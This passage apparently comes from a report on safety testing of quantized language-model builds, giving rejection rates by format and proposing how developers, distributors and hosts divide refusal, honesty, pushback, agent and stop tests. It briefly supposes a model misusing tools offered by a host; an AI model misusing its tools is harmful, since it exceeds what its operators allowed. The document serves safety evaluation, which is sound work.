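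It can screen first, and test by format and model family. After his safety tests and judge checks, Kadadekar rejected these shares of the builds:

| Format | Builds rejected |
|---|---|
| GPTQ | 5 of 6 |
| AWQ | 4 of 5 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 3 of 6 |
| GGUF Q3_K_S | 1 of 6 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 1 of 6 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M, Q6_K and Q8_0 | 0 of 16 |

These results suggest full tests for AWQ, GPTQ and anything below four bits, and shorter tests for formats above four bits. They don't justify exempting the higher-bit formats, because finding no rejections among six Q5_K_M builds is compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 39 percent, and all the models were small. Within each family, a distributor could fully test the most heavily compressed build and spot-check the others, since damage doesn't always increase steadily as bits fall. The refusal-template screen can help decide which builds to test first,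 once it is recalibrated for the models in question.

No single party has both the access and the budget for everything:

| Party | Special access | Tests to run | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The parent, its training history, private test items | The full procedure on every official build and on one build in each popular format | The parent's answers item by item, with prompts and judge instructions |
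| Distributor | The exact files and download counts | File checks, refusal and short questions for each format and family; honesty, pushback and agent tests on the most popular builds | Results for each file, and the tests it did not run |
| Host | Live settings, system messages, real tools | Refusal and pushback at the settings users get; agent and stop tests with the tools it offers | The precision it serves and the date of its last check |

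The developer can probably help most by publishing the parent model's answers. A distributor can then count flips without paying to run a large 16-bit model. Publishing every test item would let the answers leak into training data, so the developer should keep a second set of items private, as Gray Swan does, and run it on popular builds itself.

A volunteer with one graphics card can still record the file's details, run the refusal tests and try a few hundred pushback questions. A volunteer who has merged two models should state on the page that nobody else may have tested the combination. Only the host knows the live cache setting and can take a tool away from a model that misuses it, so the host has a duty that the others can't perform.

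The EU and California rules rarely apply to the people who make and share builds, so most of this testing would have to be voluntary or required by the terms that customers and download sites set. The large repackaging groups on Hugging Face would be the obvious place to start.
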